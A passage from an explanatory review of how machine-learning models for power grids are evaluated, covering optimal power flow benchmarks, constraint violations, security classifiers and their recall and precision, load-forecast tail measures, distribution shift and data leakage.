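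| Neural network trained on cost and penalties, without solved examples | 4.586% | 0.018 | 0.264% | 0.4 ms |

Linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost but violated limits. Generators accounted for about nine-tenths of its violation score. The worst generator was outside its range by an average of 0.444 units, or about 44 MW. As in the example of the town, the errors that raised the cost and the errors that broke limits nearly cancelled out in the total cost.

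Accuracy is also a poor guide to which models violate network limits least. The model in the last row, which was trained without solved examples, has four times the error of the one in the first row, but its violation score is 30 times lower. Training this way does not always keep violations low, though. In the AC version, the same method had an error of over 100% on the 300-bus system and one of the worst violation scores.

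Liu and colleagues also ranked the methods on error, violations, cost gap and speed together. A method reached the top level if no other method was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. Linear regression reached the top level on every DC system, but the fastest method always does, however many limits it violates. The ordinary neural network came first in the AC ranking, ahead of linear regression.

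Violations grew with the size of the grid. In the training data for the DC version, the number of different combinations of binding limits rose from 3 on the 30-bus system to 64 on the 118-bus and 1,032 on the 300-bus. For the AC version it reached 2,372, even though Liu and colleagues counted only generator limits. With 10,000 training cases, each combination averaged about four examples.

### Cases that drop out of the score

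The benchmark's AC scores cover only the test cases in which the power-flow calculation converged, meaning that it found a consistent set of voltages and flows. On the 300-bus system, it converged for all 1,000 cases with most methods, but for only 37.8% with the graph neural network. With one hybrid method that predicts which limits are binding, it converged for 3.3%, so that method's published scores are based on 33 cases.

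The excluded cases are probably among the worst, since a calculation is more likely to fail when the settings are far from any workable operating point. Leaving them out makes the weaker models look better than they are. The graph neural network had the fourth-smallest cost gap of the 12 AC methods on the 300-bus system, but that figure excludes the 622 cases in which its settings produced no result. Every such score should therefore appear with the convergence rate.

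A power-flow solver's failure to converge doesn't prove that the settings are impossible. In *PF∆*, Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025) ran a standard solver on cases known to have a solution. Starting with every voltage at its nominal value, the solver converged in 65.7% of cases on a 118-bus system and 43.4% on a 500-bus system. Whatever the cause, an operator whose software fails to converge can't use the settings without further work.

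### Heavier demand and new limits

On the 118-bus AC system, the top-ranked model, an ordinary neural network, had an error of 0.306%. When Liu and colleagues tested it, without retraining, on a heavily loaded and congested version of the grid, its error rose to 87.063%. Linear regression's error reached 100.55%, and the power flow did not converge in any of the graph neural network's cases.

The neural network had been trained on a lightly loaded grid, so it scheduled too little generation. The power-flow calculation assigned the shortfall to the slack generator, which exceeded its limit by an average of 17.2 units, or about 1,700 MW. The resulting dispatch appeared 25.5% cheaper than the optimum. Training the physics-informed models with penalties didn't help, because the penalties were based on the old grid's limits.

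This is a severe form of distribution shift, and in one respect an unfair test. The congested version has different operating limits as well as higher demand, but most of the models receive only demand as input, so they had no information about the new limits. A milder test kept the limits but roughly doubled the random variation in demand. The neural network's error rose from 0.306% to 1.549%, and its average worst line overload rose from 0.5% to 3.2%. These fivefold to sixfold increases better indicate how a model might perform in an unusual week on an otherwise unchanged grid.

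Only two methods kept violations low on the congested grid. Both run an optimisation after the prediction, and Liu and colleagues gave that optimisation the new limits.

### What more training data improves

Developers usually respond to a poor model by collecting more data. Liu and colleagues trained their methods on 1,000 to 35,000 cases from the 118-bus system and fitted a power law to each measure:

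m(N) = A (N / 10,000)^α

where N is the number of training cases. For the ordinary neural network on the AC version, α was −0.555 for the prediction error and −0.154 for reactive-power violations. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about 32% but the violations by only about 10%. The second fit is rough, and the violations went up and down along the way.

On the DC version, the neural network's error fell from 1.790% to 0.324%, and its average worst line overload fell from 4.3% to 0.4%. But its generator violations rose from 0.001 to 0.013 units. That is still only about 1 MW, but a developer who looked only at the error would have assumed that the violations had fallen too.

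An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* (Liu, He and Chen, 2026), found a similar split. For AC-OPF on a 118-bus system, increasing the training data from 100 to 40,000 cases reduced the error by 91% and line overloads by 95%, but reactive-power violations by only 18%.

The January study's DC results are more dramatic but hard to believe. The error fell by 95%, to 0.14%, while the worst generator violation stayed at about 640 MW. If the solver's answers respect the limits, no generator can exceed its limit by more than its own prediction error, and all the errors together come to 0.14% of total generation. A 640 MW violation would then require total generation of over 450,000 MW, which is implausibly large for this system. The limits used for scoring probably didn't match those in the data, though the study attributes the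 result to the linear approximation. In the October benchmark, the corresponding violation was about 2 MW.

The January study also compared an ordinary neural network with a physics-informed one. After a short training run on 40,000 AC cases, the physics-informed model had four times the error (2.29% against 0.57%), but its generator violations were 140 times smaller and its reactive-power violations 2.8 times smaller. The benefit was less clear in the benchmark. On its 118-bus system, the neural network with penalties had lower reactive-power violations but higher voltage violations than the ordinary one, and the two violation scores were almost equal.

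### Average and largest errors

Reporting the largest violation as well as the average is an easy improvement. PF∆ reports both for power flow, which is a simpler task than OPF because the generator settings are known and the model only has to predict the resulting voltages and flows. The dataset holds 859,800 solved cases on grids of 14 to 2,000 buses, including cases with one or two lines or generators out of service.

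A correct solution balances the power at every bus. Rivera and colleagues therefore scored models by the mismatch, the power left unaccounted for at a bus:

|ΔSᵢ| = √(Δpᵢ² + Δqᵢ²)

where Δp and Δq are the imbalances in active and reactive power. The score doesn't depend on a stored answer, which is useful because the equations can have more than one solution.

A graph neural network called CANOS-PF, trained on the intact 118-bus grid, had an average mismatch of 0.027 per unit and a largest mismatch of 2.1 on other cases from that grid. A mismatch of 2.1 at a single bus adds less than 0.02 to the average over 118 buses, so the average can be low even when one bus is off by about 210 MVA. With one component out of service, the average rose to 0.70 and the largest to about 240, or 24,000 MVA. Adding such outages to the training data reduced these to 0.059 and 9.1.

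Average and largest mismatch can rank models differently. On cases close to voltage collapse, where the grid can't carry any more load, CANOS-PF had a slightly lower average mismatch than GNS-S (0.72 units compared with 0.77), but its largest mismatch was about twice as large (40 compared with 19).

The conventional solver left a mismatch of a few millionths of a unit when it converged. It took about 42 ms per case on the intact 118-bus grid and 16 ms with one component out, while CANOS-PF took 36 ms in both situations. The fastest neural network took 6.4 ms. The solver's times exclude the many cases in which it failed, most of which took longer.

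ML-OPF-Bench takes the worst violation in each case and averages these values over all cases. One case with a 50% overload and 99 with none would therefore give the same result as a 0.5% overload in every case. The share of cases with no violation would distinguish the two, and an operator would probably find it easier to interpret.

### Repairing the output

In AC-OPF, the mildest repair is the power-flow calculation, which turns the model's settings into voltages and flows that obey the physics but doesn't enforce the limits. It can even increase the measured error. One of the benchmark's models, trained on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, predicted reactive power on the 118-bus system with an error of 3.1%, but the predicted state could not exist on the grid. After the power-flow calculation made the solution physically consistent, the error was 8.4%.

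Projection goes further and moves the predicted dispatch to the nearest feasible one:

P* = the feasible dispatch P that minimises ½ ‖P − P̂‖²

where P̂ is the prediction. For DC-OPF this is a quadratic optimisation problem with a single best answer. In the example of the town, projection turns 101 MW on the line into 100 MW. It leaves 99 MW alone, because that dispatch is already feasible. The overloads disappear and the unnecessary expense stays, so the average cost ends up $15 an hour above the optimum. The benchmark shows the same effect. On the 300-bus DC system, projection removed all the violations of the neural network with penalties but raised its cost gap from 0.019% to 0.564%.

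A third method, feasibility recovery, checks the predicted AC solution against the limits and runs a full OPF solver if the solution violates any of them. Liu and colleagues applied it to the neural network with penalties. Every test case failed the check, even though the network's error on the 118-bus system was only 1.1% and its average worst line overload was 0.5%. The check rejects a dispatch for even one tiny violation, so the result doesn't mean that every dispatch was dangerous. It does suggest that the one-in-a-million calculation is more plausible than it looks.

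Even when a repair step removes every violation, the model's accuracy still affects the cost of the dispatch. For DC-OPF, projection worked in every test and took only 4.5 ms on the 118-bus system, so accuracy mattered little for meeting the DC limits. But as the training data grew from 1,000 to 30,000 cases, the cost gap after projection fell from 0.566% to 0.040%, while violations stayed at zero. On the congested grid, where the prediction before repair was off by 66%, projection again removed every violation but left the dispatch 3.8% too expensive. Projection onto the DC limits also can't guarantee that the AC limits hold.

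The time saving is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report that the conventional solver takes 420 ms on the 118-bus DC problem, which makes projection look about 90 times faster. But projection also solves an optimisation problem, with the same limits and about the same number of variables. A good solver should take a similar time on both, so much of the apparent advantage may come from comparing projection with a slow solver.

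For AC-OPF, repair removed most of the reason for using the model:

| System | Prediction only | With feasibility recovery | Conventional solver | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | 10 ms | 233 ms | 67 ms | none reported |
| 118-bus | 11 ms | 564 ms | 433 ms | none reported |
| 300-bus | 18 ms | 1,553 ms | 14,093 ms | 10.8% |

On the two smaller systems, predicting and then repairing took longer than solving the problem from scratch. The repaired answers were nearly perfect because the solver had produced them. On the 300-bus system, repair was nine times faster than the reference solver, but it failed in 108 of the 1,000 cases and returned the unrepaired result. Both methods involve a full OPF solution for every case, so different software or settings may explain much of the difference in speed.

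Feasibility recovery would save time if most predictions passed the check. On the 118-bus system, a model whose predictions passed nine times out of ten would need about 67 ms on average, less than a sixth of the solver's time. The pass rate therefore determines the model's speed in use, and a developer can't work it out from MAE.

### Proving a worst case

Testing more cases can't establish a model's largest error, because there are too many possible inputs. Testing every combination of ten values for each of ten inputs would take ten billion cases, and the benchmark's 118-bus AC models have 198 inputs. Formal verification instead solves an optimisation problem to find the worst output over a whole range of inputs.

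Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, explain how this works for a common type of neural network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum ẑ of its inputs and outputs z = max(ẑ, 0), which is the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Four linear constraints and a variable b, which can only be 0 or 1, describe this exactly:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

z ≤ ẑ_max · b

z ≤ ẑ − ẑ_min · (1 − b)

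Here ẑ_min and ẑ_max are the lowest and highest possible values of the sum. The constraints force z to equal ẑ if b is 1 and to be zero if b is 0. Writing every neuron this way turns the neural network into constraints that a solver for mixed-integer problems, such as unit commitment, can handle.

The developer then uses the solver to maximise a violation, for example the flow on a line minus its rating, over all demands within a chosen range. For DC-OPF this is straightforward because the flows are linear in the dispatch. If the solver finishes and the maximum is 3 MW, no demand in that range can make the model overload the line by more than 3 MW. In principle, this gives the developer the margin that MAE can't provide. However, lowering the line's rating by 3 MW in the training data doesn't guarantee that the line will stay within its actual rating, because retraining produces a different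 neural network with its own worst case.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis introduced this kind of verification to power systems, applying it to neural networks that classify grid states as secure or insecure. Researchers later extended it to models for DC-OPF and AC-OPF. Stiasny and colleagues also describe a procedure that finds the input with the worst violation, solves that case correctly and adds it to the training data.

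The main obstacle is computing time. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations of b that the solver must consider. Stiasny and colleagues cite work that verified neural networks with over 1,000 neurons in tens of seconds, after removing many of their connections. The benchmark's basic model for the 300-bus AC system has 768 neurons in its hidden layers, so verifying models of this size may be feasible. Stiasny and colleagues also report that optimisation with an embedded neural network becomes nearly intractable at thousands of neurons.

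A guarantee also covers only the range of inputs and the grid limits that the developer specified, so it would not have protected the benchmark's models when both changed. It does not account for how likely each input is, so the worst case may be a demand pattern that never occurs.

*Closing the Loop* uses verification to improve the training data as well. Its framework has five stages: creating the data, preparing it, training the model, assessing it and embedding it in a larger optimisation. Developers often run these once, in order. Stiasny and colleagues send the results of the assessment back to the first stage in two ways:

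1. They run the partly trained neural network on a large number of random inputs, perhaps a million, and pick those for which it predicts a value near the stability limit. They simulate a selection of these and add the results to the training data.
2. They use the exact constraints to find regions in which the prediction can't reach the critical range. New training cases then come from outside these regions.

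Stiasny and colleagues applied the framework to a planned North Sea wind hub, where a neural network predicts the hub's stability margin after the loss of any one turbine. A worst-case guarantee on the network's error would also require the true margin in a form that the solver can handle. Calculating that margin involves a series of power flows and a dynamic model with 164 state variables, which they considered too complex for a guarantee across the whole operating range. They could verify what the network would predict, but they still needed simulations to check whether those predictions were right.

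## Rare dangerous cases and average scores

A security classifier is meant to find the few operating points at which a fault would cause serious trouble. Most operating points are secure, so an average score mostly reflects how well the classifier handles secure ones.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test points are insecure. A classifier that labels every point secure is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99%. A classifier that misses only 5 of the insecure points but raises 295 false alarms makes 300 mistakes, so its accuracy is 97%.

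### Recall, precision and base rates

The constant classifier has a recall of 0% and the working classifier has a recall of 95%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Of the working classifier's 390 alarms, 95 are correct, which is a precision of 24%. Precision is undefined for the constant classifier because it never raises an alarm.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate π, the share of all points that are insecure. If r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of secure points that trigger an alarm, here 295/9,900 or 3%), then

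precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With the same r and f, the working classifier would have a precision of 97% if half of all points were insecure, but 3% if only one in 1,000 were. Simulated data often have high base rates. In *A Benchmark Graph Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment* (2026), which covers 20,000 scenarios on a nine-bus system, the share of unstable cases ranges from 27.3% to 72.7% depending on the fault's location. Precision on such data is a poor predictor of how many alarms would be false in a control room.

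In *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026) estimated the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last before the generators lose synchronism. Their method bases its estimates on similar past cases. It refers an operating state for full simulation if the state's lowest estimate is below a threshold or an estimate is missing. The table shows the results on a 39-bus test grid with 21,783 states. The accuracies are calculated from the published recall and false-alarm rates.

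| Threshold | Unsafe states | Recall | Accuracy | States referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 514 | 70.2% | 99.2% | 1.8% |
| 150 ms | 2,207 | 90.9% | 97.8% | 10.5% |
| 200 ms | 5,908 | 94.5% | 96.6% | 27.5% |

Accuracy is highest at the threshold where the method misses the largest share of unsafe states, although each threshold defines a different classification problem. At 100 ms, the method misses 153 of 514 unsafe states.

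Referring more states can easily raise recall, and referring all of them gives 100%. Cerar and colleagues therefore subtract the share of states referred, which is the recall that random referral would achieve on average. At 200 ms, the difference is 67.0 percentage points on the test grid but only 16.3 on seven months of data from ELES, the Slovenian grid operator. Recall on the ELES data was 97.5%, but the method referred 81.3% of states. Many of those referrals were unavoidable, because 62.4% of the states were unsafe by this criterion.

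Another option is the geometric mean of the recalls for the two classes, which *MoE-GraphSAGE-Based Integrated Evaluation of Transient Rotor Angle and Voltage Stability* (2025) reports alongside accuracy. The constant classifier scores 0% on this metric and the working classifier scores 96%. But a given percentage of misses lowers the score as much as the same percentage of false alarms, regardless of the harm each causes.

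### The cost of a miss and a false alarm

Suppose responding to an alarm, right or wrong, costs $5,000 in more expensive generation. An outage would cost $100 million, and the fault that would cause it has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so a missed insecure point costs $100,000 on average. Over the 10,000 points, the constant classifier costs $10 million. The working classifier costs $2.45 million, made up of $500,000 for 5 misses and $1.95 million for 390 responses.

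In calm weather, the probability of the fault might be only 1 in 10,000, which lowers the cost of a miss to $10,000. The constant classifier then costs $1 million and the working classifier $2 million. Responding to the alarms is worthwhile only if precision times the cost of a miss exceeds the cost of a response. At a precision of 24%, a miss has to cost at least $20,500.

Operators who follow the N-1 standard don't make this calculation, because they must protect the grid against every listed fault, however unlikely. The constant classifier is useless to them whatever prices the calculation uses.

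### Probabilities and movable thresholds

If a classifier outputs a probability, the operator can change the threshold for an alarm as costs and weather change. Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, proposed a way to do this. Let p̂ be the model's probability that the grid would stay secure after a fault, and q the probability that the fault occurs. Calling the point secure carries a risk of C_miss · q · (1 − p̂), and calling it insecure carries a risk of C_false · (1 − q) · p̂. "Secure" is the less risky answer if

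p̂ > C_miss · q / (C_miss · q + C_false · (1 − q))

In one example, a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm and the fault has a probability of 0.0002, so the threshold is 67%. For another fault, with a cost ratio of 500 and a probability of 0.0003, the threshold is 13%. The formula would then label a point secure even if the model gave it an 80% chance of failing after that fault, because the remaining 20% chance of staying secure is above the threshold. "Secure" here means that prevention isn't worth the money, which is not how control rooms normally use the word.

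The threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate, and many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 that isn't a probability. Cremer and Strbac used AdaBoost, which combines the votes of 100 very small decision trees into a score s. They converted the score with a method called Platt scaling:

p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(as + b))

They fitted a and b on 875 separate operating points. To check the calibration, they grouped test points by predicted probability and compared each group's average prediction with the share that was actually secure. Calibration reduced the mean squared difference from 0.077 to 0.003, which means the typical gap fell from about 28 percentage points to about 5. With uncalibrated scores, risk stayed high under the cost-based threshold, especially when misses were very expensive.

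Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a model calibrated on data in which half the points are insecure gives a point a 50% chance of being insecure. On a grid where 1% of points are insecure, the correct figure is 1%, if the distribution of points within each class is unchanged.

### The French case study

Cremer and Strbac's larger test used 5,000 operating conditions of the French transmission grid, which has 1,886 buses. They trained a separate classifier to predict overloads for each of 11 faults and tested each one on 1,500 conditions. Of the 16,500 predictions, 1,093 were wrong, an error rate of 6.6%.

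They then ranked the predictions by risk and checked the riskiest with conventional simulation. The first 2,215 checks found half of the wrong predictions, whereas random checking would have taken about 8,250. The risk fell by half after 1,167 checks. One full simulation of the French grid takes about 57 seconds on a computing cluster, so 2,215 of them would take 35 hours one after another, and an operator would have to run many in parallel.

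Cremer and Strbac report that their method can cut the number of simulations by up to 95% without increasing risk. That figure comes from a six-bus grid, where 104 checks out of 3,000 found every error. An operator couldn't have known it was safe to stop after 104, since only the remaining checks could confirm that no errors were left.

The costs and fault probabilities in the French study were picked at random from short lists, so the study doesn't estimate real savings. Cremer and Strbac also tested the effect of errors in these inputs. Overestimating all the costs or all the probabilities tenfold raised the risk significantly. Overestimating both raised it drastically, though the method still did better than a standard classifier. For example, with a cost ratio of 1,000 and a fault probability of 0.0005, the threshold is 33%. If both are ten times too high, the threshold becomes 98%, and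 the model raises an alarm for almost any point with even slight uncertainty.

*Data-Driven Generator Transient Prediction for Digital Twin Decision Support* (2026) puts a band around each prediction of a generator's voltage and frequency, and uses calibration data to make the bands wide enough to contain 90% of outcomes. Because a generator is steady most of the time, the bands could contain 90% of outcomes overall and still miss most of those during disturbances. The study therefore also calculated coverage with more weight on events, and got 90.08%, compared with 90.17% overall.

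However, cost-based thresholds are not yet standard. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) reports recall for unstable events as well as accuracy, but labels a case unstable whenever the predicted probability of instability exceeds 0.5. This threshold minimizes expected cost only if a miss and a false alarm cost the same on average.

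### Detecting, classifying and locating faults

A protection relay has to act before anyone can review an alarm. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for learned protection models that uses simulated voltage and current waveforms from four grids of 20 to 345 kV. It covers 12 functions in 24 tasks, because some functions are tested separately with measurements from one end of a line, both ends or the whole grid. The model receives 50 milliseconds of data and has to determine, for example, whether there is a fault, what type it is or where it is on the line.

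The main score is balanced accuracy, the average recall across all classes. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 with two classes and 0.11 with nine. The table gives the results for the learned models with the best validation scores.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | balanced accuracy 0.83–0.95 |
| Classifying a fault | about 0.86 on a double-line grid, 0.52–0.67 on a medium-voltage grid |
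| Detecting any event, including switching | 0.88–0.93 |
| Classifying the event | 0.64–0.78 |
| Locating a fault | average error of 16–24% of the line's length |

Some of the gap between detection and classification scores comes from the number of classes. A score of 0.86 on seven fault types is 84% of the way from chance to perfect, the same as a score of 0.92 on detection. But on the medium-voltage grid, with nine types, classification gets only 46–63% of the way from chance to perfect. Fault location was worse still on that grid, where measurements from one end of the line gave an error of 23.9%, hardly better than always guessing the average position.

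Strong performance at detection doesn't carry over to the other tasks because they need different information. A fault usually changes the current sharply, which is enough for detection. The fault type depends on which phases are involved and whether current flows to earth. To work out the distance to the fault, the models had to relate voltage to current without any line parameters, although this relationship also depends on the line's impedance, the fault's resistance and the current arriving from the far end.

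The results fit this explanation. Adding measurements from the far end of the line reduced the location error on the double-line grid from 18.6% to 16.1%, but didn't consistently improve detection. Models trained on other grids could often detect faults without retraining, but with data from only one end their location errors were 27–34%, about as bad as guessing.

Models with good detection scores can still miss many windows that contain a fault. On two of the grids, the models missed 19–26% of these windows. A relay using them could miss a smaller share of faults, because a new window starts every 5 milliseconds and a missed window may only delay the trip. Some of the missed windows may also contain only the first few milliseconds of a fault.

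False alarms could be a bigger problem. At one window every 5 milliseconds, a relay makes over 17 million decisions a day, nearly all of them with no fault present. One false alarm per million decisions would mean 17 a day, unless the relay waited for several alarms in a row. The benchmark's fault-detection task can't measure the false-alarm rate well, because its fault-free windows come only from just before or after a fault. They leave out ordinary switching, which a relay might mistake for a fault.

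Oelhaf and colleagues also tested a simple version of a conventional overcurrent relay, which signals a fault when the highest phase current exceeds a threshold. Under conditions that differed from the training data, this rule scored 0.916 on the double-line grid, while the learned model, a random forest (a combination of decision trees), scored 0.499. The random forest signalled a fault in nearly every window, so its recall was close to 100%. On a 39-bus grid, the rule scored 0.914 and the learned model scored 0.886. Neural networks often scored about 0.99 under the same change in conditions, so not all learned protection fails this way. Still, the random forest's failure suggests that a good validation score is a weak reason to replace a working relay.

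### Tail measures for load forecasts

For a load forecast, the dangerous cases are the hours in which demand is far above the forecast. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, proposed two measures for these cases. With y as the actual demand and ŷ as the forecast, they are

under-prediction rate = the share of hours in which y > ŷ

reserve requirement = the 99.5th percentile of max(0, (y − ŷ) / ŷ)

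The reserve requirement is the extra capacity, as a percentage of the forecast, that would have been enough in all but one hour in 200. The under-prediction rate does not measure the size of a shortfall. In the earlier example of four forecasts, forecast A is too low in 50% of hours and forecast C in only 5%, but C's shortfalls are ten times as large.

Hong and Lee compared several neural networks on data from the California ISO. They trained each one on squared error, on several quantiles of demand at once, and on quantiles with a penalty for forecasting too high. The table shows seven of the twelve results for forecasts 24 hours ahead. The last column is a rough calculation of the forecast plus reserve in an hour with 30,000 MW of demand, based on each model's average bias.

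| Model and training | MAPE | Under-prediction rate | Reserve requirement | Average bias | Forecast plus reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba, quantiles | 3.63% | 34.0% | 13.65% | +405 MW | 34,600 MW |
| Mamba-ProbTSF, quantiles and penalty | 3.84% | 64.3% | 17.45% | −326 MW | 34,900 MW |
| S-Mamba, quantiles and penalty | 3.86% | 31.2% | 12.75% | +508 MW | 34,400 MW |
| PowerMamba, squared error | 3.95% | 38.4% | 12.91% | +371 MW | 34,300 MW |
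| PowerMamba, quantiles and penalty | 9.01% | 6.2% | 7.42% | +2,027 MW | 34,400 MW |
| iTransformer, squared error | 9.34% | 50.6% | 28.70% | +109 MW | 38,800 MW |
| iTransformer, quantiles | 10.08% | 21.2% | 13.83% | +1,862 MW | 36,300 MW |

Mamba-ProbTSF and S-Mamba with the penalty have almost the same MAPE, but Mamba-ProbTSF needs about a third more reserve. PowerMamba with the penalty has the lowest reserve requirement and under-prediction rate, despite a MAPE of 9.01%, because its forecasts are over 2,000 MW too high on average and so already include much of the reserve. The penalty was meant to prevent this over-forecasting, but training was unstable. Hong and Lee call the effect "fake safety" and recommend reporting the bias together with the tail measures.

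Adding the forecast and the reserve removes most of the differences. The totals in the first five rows are within about 600 MW of one another, although the MAPEs range from 3.63% to 9.01%. But for iTransformer, training on quantiles lowers the total by about 2,500 MW even though it raises the MAPE, so that improvement is at least partly real.

Small differences in MAPE deserve little weight here, because Hong and Lee report two day-ahead values for iTransformer without weather data, 6.85% and 5.37%, apparently from the same kind of test.

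### Recall measured on 20 insecure cases

Tail measures rest on few events. Only about 44 hours a year lie beyond the 99.5th percentile, and many of them may fall in the same heat wave. Recall has the same weakness. If a classifier detects 19 of 20 insecure cases, its measured recall is 95%, but the true value could be much lower. For a measured recall r on n cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is

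[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model detects 19 of 20 unsafe states, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 76% to 99%. If it detects 95 of 100, the interval is 89% to 98%. Cerar and colleagues had 514 unsafe states, so they could measure their model's recall of 70% to within about 4 percentage points.

A perfect score on 20 cases is also weak evidence. A classifier that misses 14% of insecure points still has a 5% chance of detecting all 20. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, a developer needs about 300 insecure cases with no misses. At a base rate of 1%, that takes about 30,000 operating points, or more than three years of hourly data. Even this is optimistic, because the calculation assumes independent cases, and 20 insecure hours from two stormy afternoons are closer to two independent cases than to 20.

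Accuracy has a much narrower interval, but only because there are so many secure cases. The constant classifier's accuracy is 99% plus or minus 0.2 percentage points.

Recorded data may contain no dangerous cases. None of the 4,393 ELES states was unsafe at the 100 ms threshold, so Cerar and colleagues could not calculate recall at that threshold.

### Simulating more rare cases

Developers can generate insecure cases by simulation. With importance sampling, they draw operating points from a distribution g(x) in which insecure cases are common, then give each point a weight w = h(x)/g(x), where h(x) describes how often that point occurs on the real grid. The estimated recall is the total weight of the detected insecure cases divided by the total weight of all insecure cases.

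The weights can undo much of the benefit. Suppose a developer simulates 200 insecure cases, 199 with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 100. If the model misses only the case with weight 100, its weighted recall is 199/299, or 67%. The effective number of cases, commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw², is about nine.

Importance sampling also requires a good estimate of h(x) for rare conditions, which have the least data. A simulator produces only the kinds of failure that its developers have modelled. If evaluators leave out the importance weights, recall can still be useful as long as the simulated insecure cases resemble the real ones, but precision needs correcting with the real base rate.

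Cremer and Strbac mention SMOTE, a method for unbalanced training data that creates new insecure cases by interpolating between existing ones. This is fast because it needs no new simulations, but a point halfway between two insecure points may be secure or may not satisfy the power-flow equations. Interpolated cases may help in training but don't belong in a test set.

A developer can report the counts as well as the percentage, whatever the source of the cases. An operator can learn the number of cases and their source from "19 of 20, all simulated", but not from "95%".

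## Differences between test data and the grid in service

A test score covers only the conditions in the test data. The fourth assumption is that conditions on the grid will stay similar to these, in which case the score predicts deployed performance. But grids change every day, and some common ways of building a test set hide how a model handles the changes.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

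Let p(x) describe how often each input x occurs, and p(y | x) how likely each outcome y is for that input. Together they determine how often each pair of input and outcome occurs:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. Under concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input leads to a different outcome.

A cold spell with temperatures below any in the training data is a covariate shift. Suppose the coldest hour in the training data was −5 °C, when demand was 40,000 MW, and that demand had risen by 500 MW for each degree of cooling down to that temperature. Below −5 °C, heat pumps switch on their electric back-up heaters and demand rises by 900 MW per degree, reaching 46,300 MW at −12 °C. A model that extends the straight line predicts 43,500 MW, which is 2,800 MW too low. Standard decision trees give the same forecast at −12 °C as at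 −5 °C, about 40,000 MW, which is about 6,300 MW too low. ERCOT's main forecasts rely mostly on decision trees, which may be one reason it uses a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

A line outage can cause a concept shift. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, together carry 150 MW to a town. If one trips, the other two carry 75 MW each, so the grid is N-1 secure. Then engineers take one line out for maintenance. If another line tripped now, the last one would have to carry all 150 MW, so the grid is no longer N-1 secure. Demand and generation have not changed, so a classifier that takes only those as input still labels the grid secure.

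The type of shift depends partly on the model's inputs. If the classifier also received the status of each line, the outage would change x and count as a covariate shift. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026) describes the true label as a function of the grid's state and a scenario, which includes the topology and the fault's location. A classifier trained on one scenario is not guaranteed to be accurate on another. Adding the scenario to the inputs helps only if the training data contain similar scenarios.

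A developer can sometimes estimate the effect of a covariate shift from existing data by giving more weight to the test cases that will become common, as long as the data include some of them. Reweighting can't correct for a concept shift, because the old outcomes are now wrong, so the developer needs new ones.

### Changes on a working grid

Operators usually meter demand after rooftop solar panels have met part of it. As households add panels, metered demand at noon on similar sunny days falls each year. This is a concept shift for any forecasting model whose inputs don't include installed solar capacity. A new data centre raises metered demand by a large amount that depends little on the weather. A model that uses only weather and calendar inputs will then forecast too low until the developer retrains it, while one that also uses recent demand will partly adjust without retraining.

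Replacing thermal plants with wind and solar affects security assessment because the grid can become less stable at the same line flows. Wind and solar plants connect through power electronics, and most don't supply the rotating mass that slows a change in frequency after a fault.

These changes build up over months, but topology changes within hours. In *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning*, Li, Drgona and colleagues (2023) counted 137 changes of line status among about 17,000 lines, 46 splits or merges of busbars, and over 300 generator start-ups and shutdowns in one day of data from a US utility, or about one change every three minutes overall.

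Li and colleagues tested programs that look for anomalies in grid measurements. Those that ignored topology raised false alarms after normal switching, and those fitted to ten topologies often gave meaningless scores on three new ones. An earlier method by some of the same researchers took topology into account and avoided both problems.

A model's own output can also change the data it later receives, but that is a separate problem.

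### Test cases that resemble the training cases

A test on shuffled hours is easy because neighbouring hours are alike. In the US utility's data, 90% of loads changed by less than 8% of their daily maximum in half an hour. If a developer puts a random 20% of half-hours in the test set, a given test case has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one neighbour in the training set. The model can score well by reproducing that neighbour's value. This is called leakage, because the training data contain information that the model would not have in use.

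Leakage can occur even when the inputs contain no measurements. *RainCheck* (2026) tested a model that predicted the next day's rainfall in Bangladesh from only the weather station and the date. The model explained 8% of the variation in rainfall when tested on later years, but 16% when tested on a random split. In the random split, the training data included other stations' rainfall for the same day, so the model could identify a wet day from the date alone.

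Outages in neighbouring counties are also related, since one storm hits many of them. In *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026) predicted outages by county along the US East Coast. They tested the same type of model on a random split, on states left out of training and on outage events left out of training. The models did well on the random split, but on the held-out states and events their accuracy fell substantially and they often failed to beat a simple baseline. The researchers conclude that models trained on public data have "limited and uncertain operational value".

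Models sometimes score well on storms held out of training. Essus and colleagues list one series of earlier studies that held out whole storms and whose models explained up to 80% of the variation in outages. Those models used data from 373 storms in parts of three New England states, so dense data from a small region may be enough to predict the next storm there. The series also measured outages differently, so its scores aren't directly comparable.

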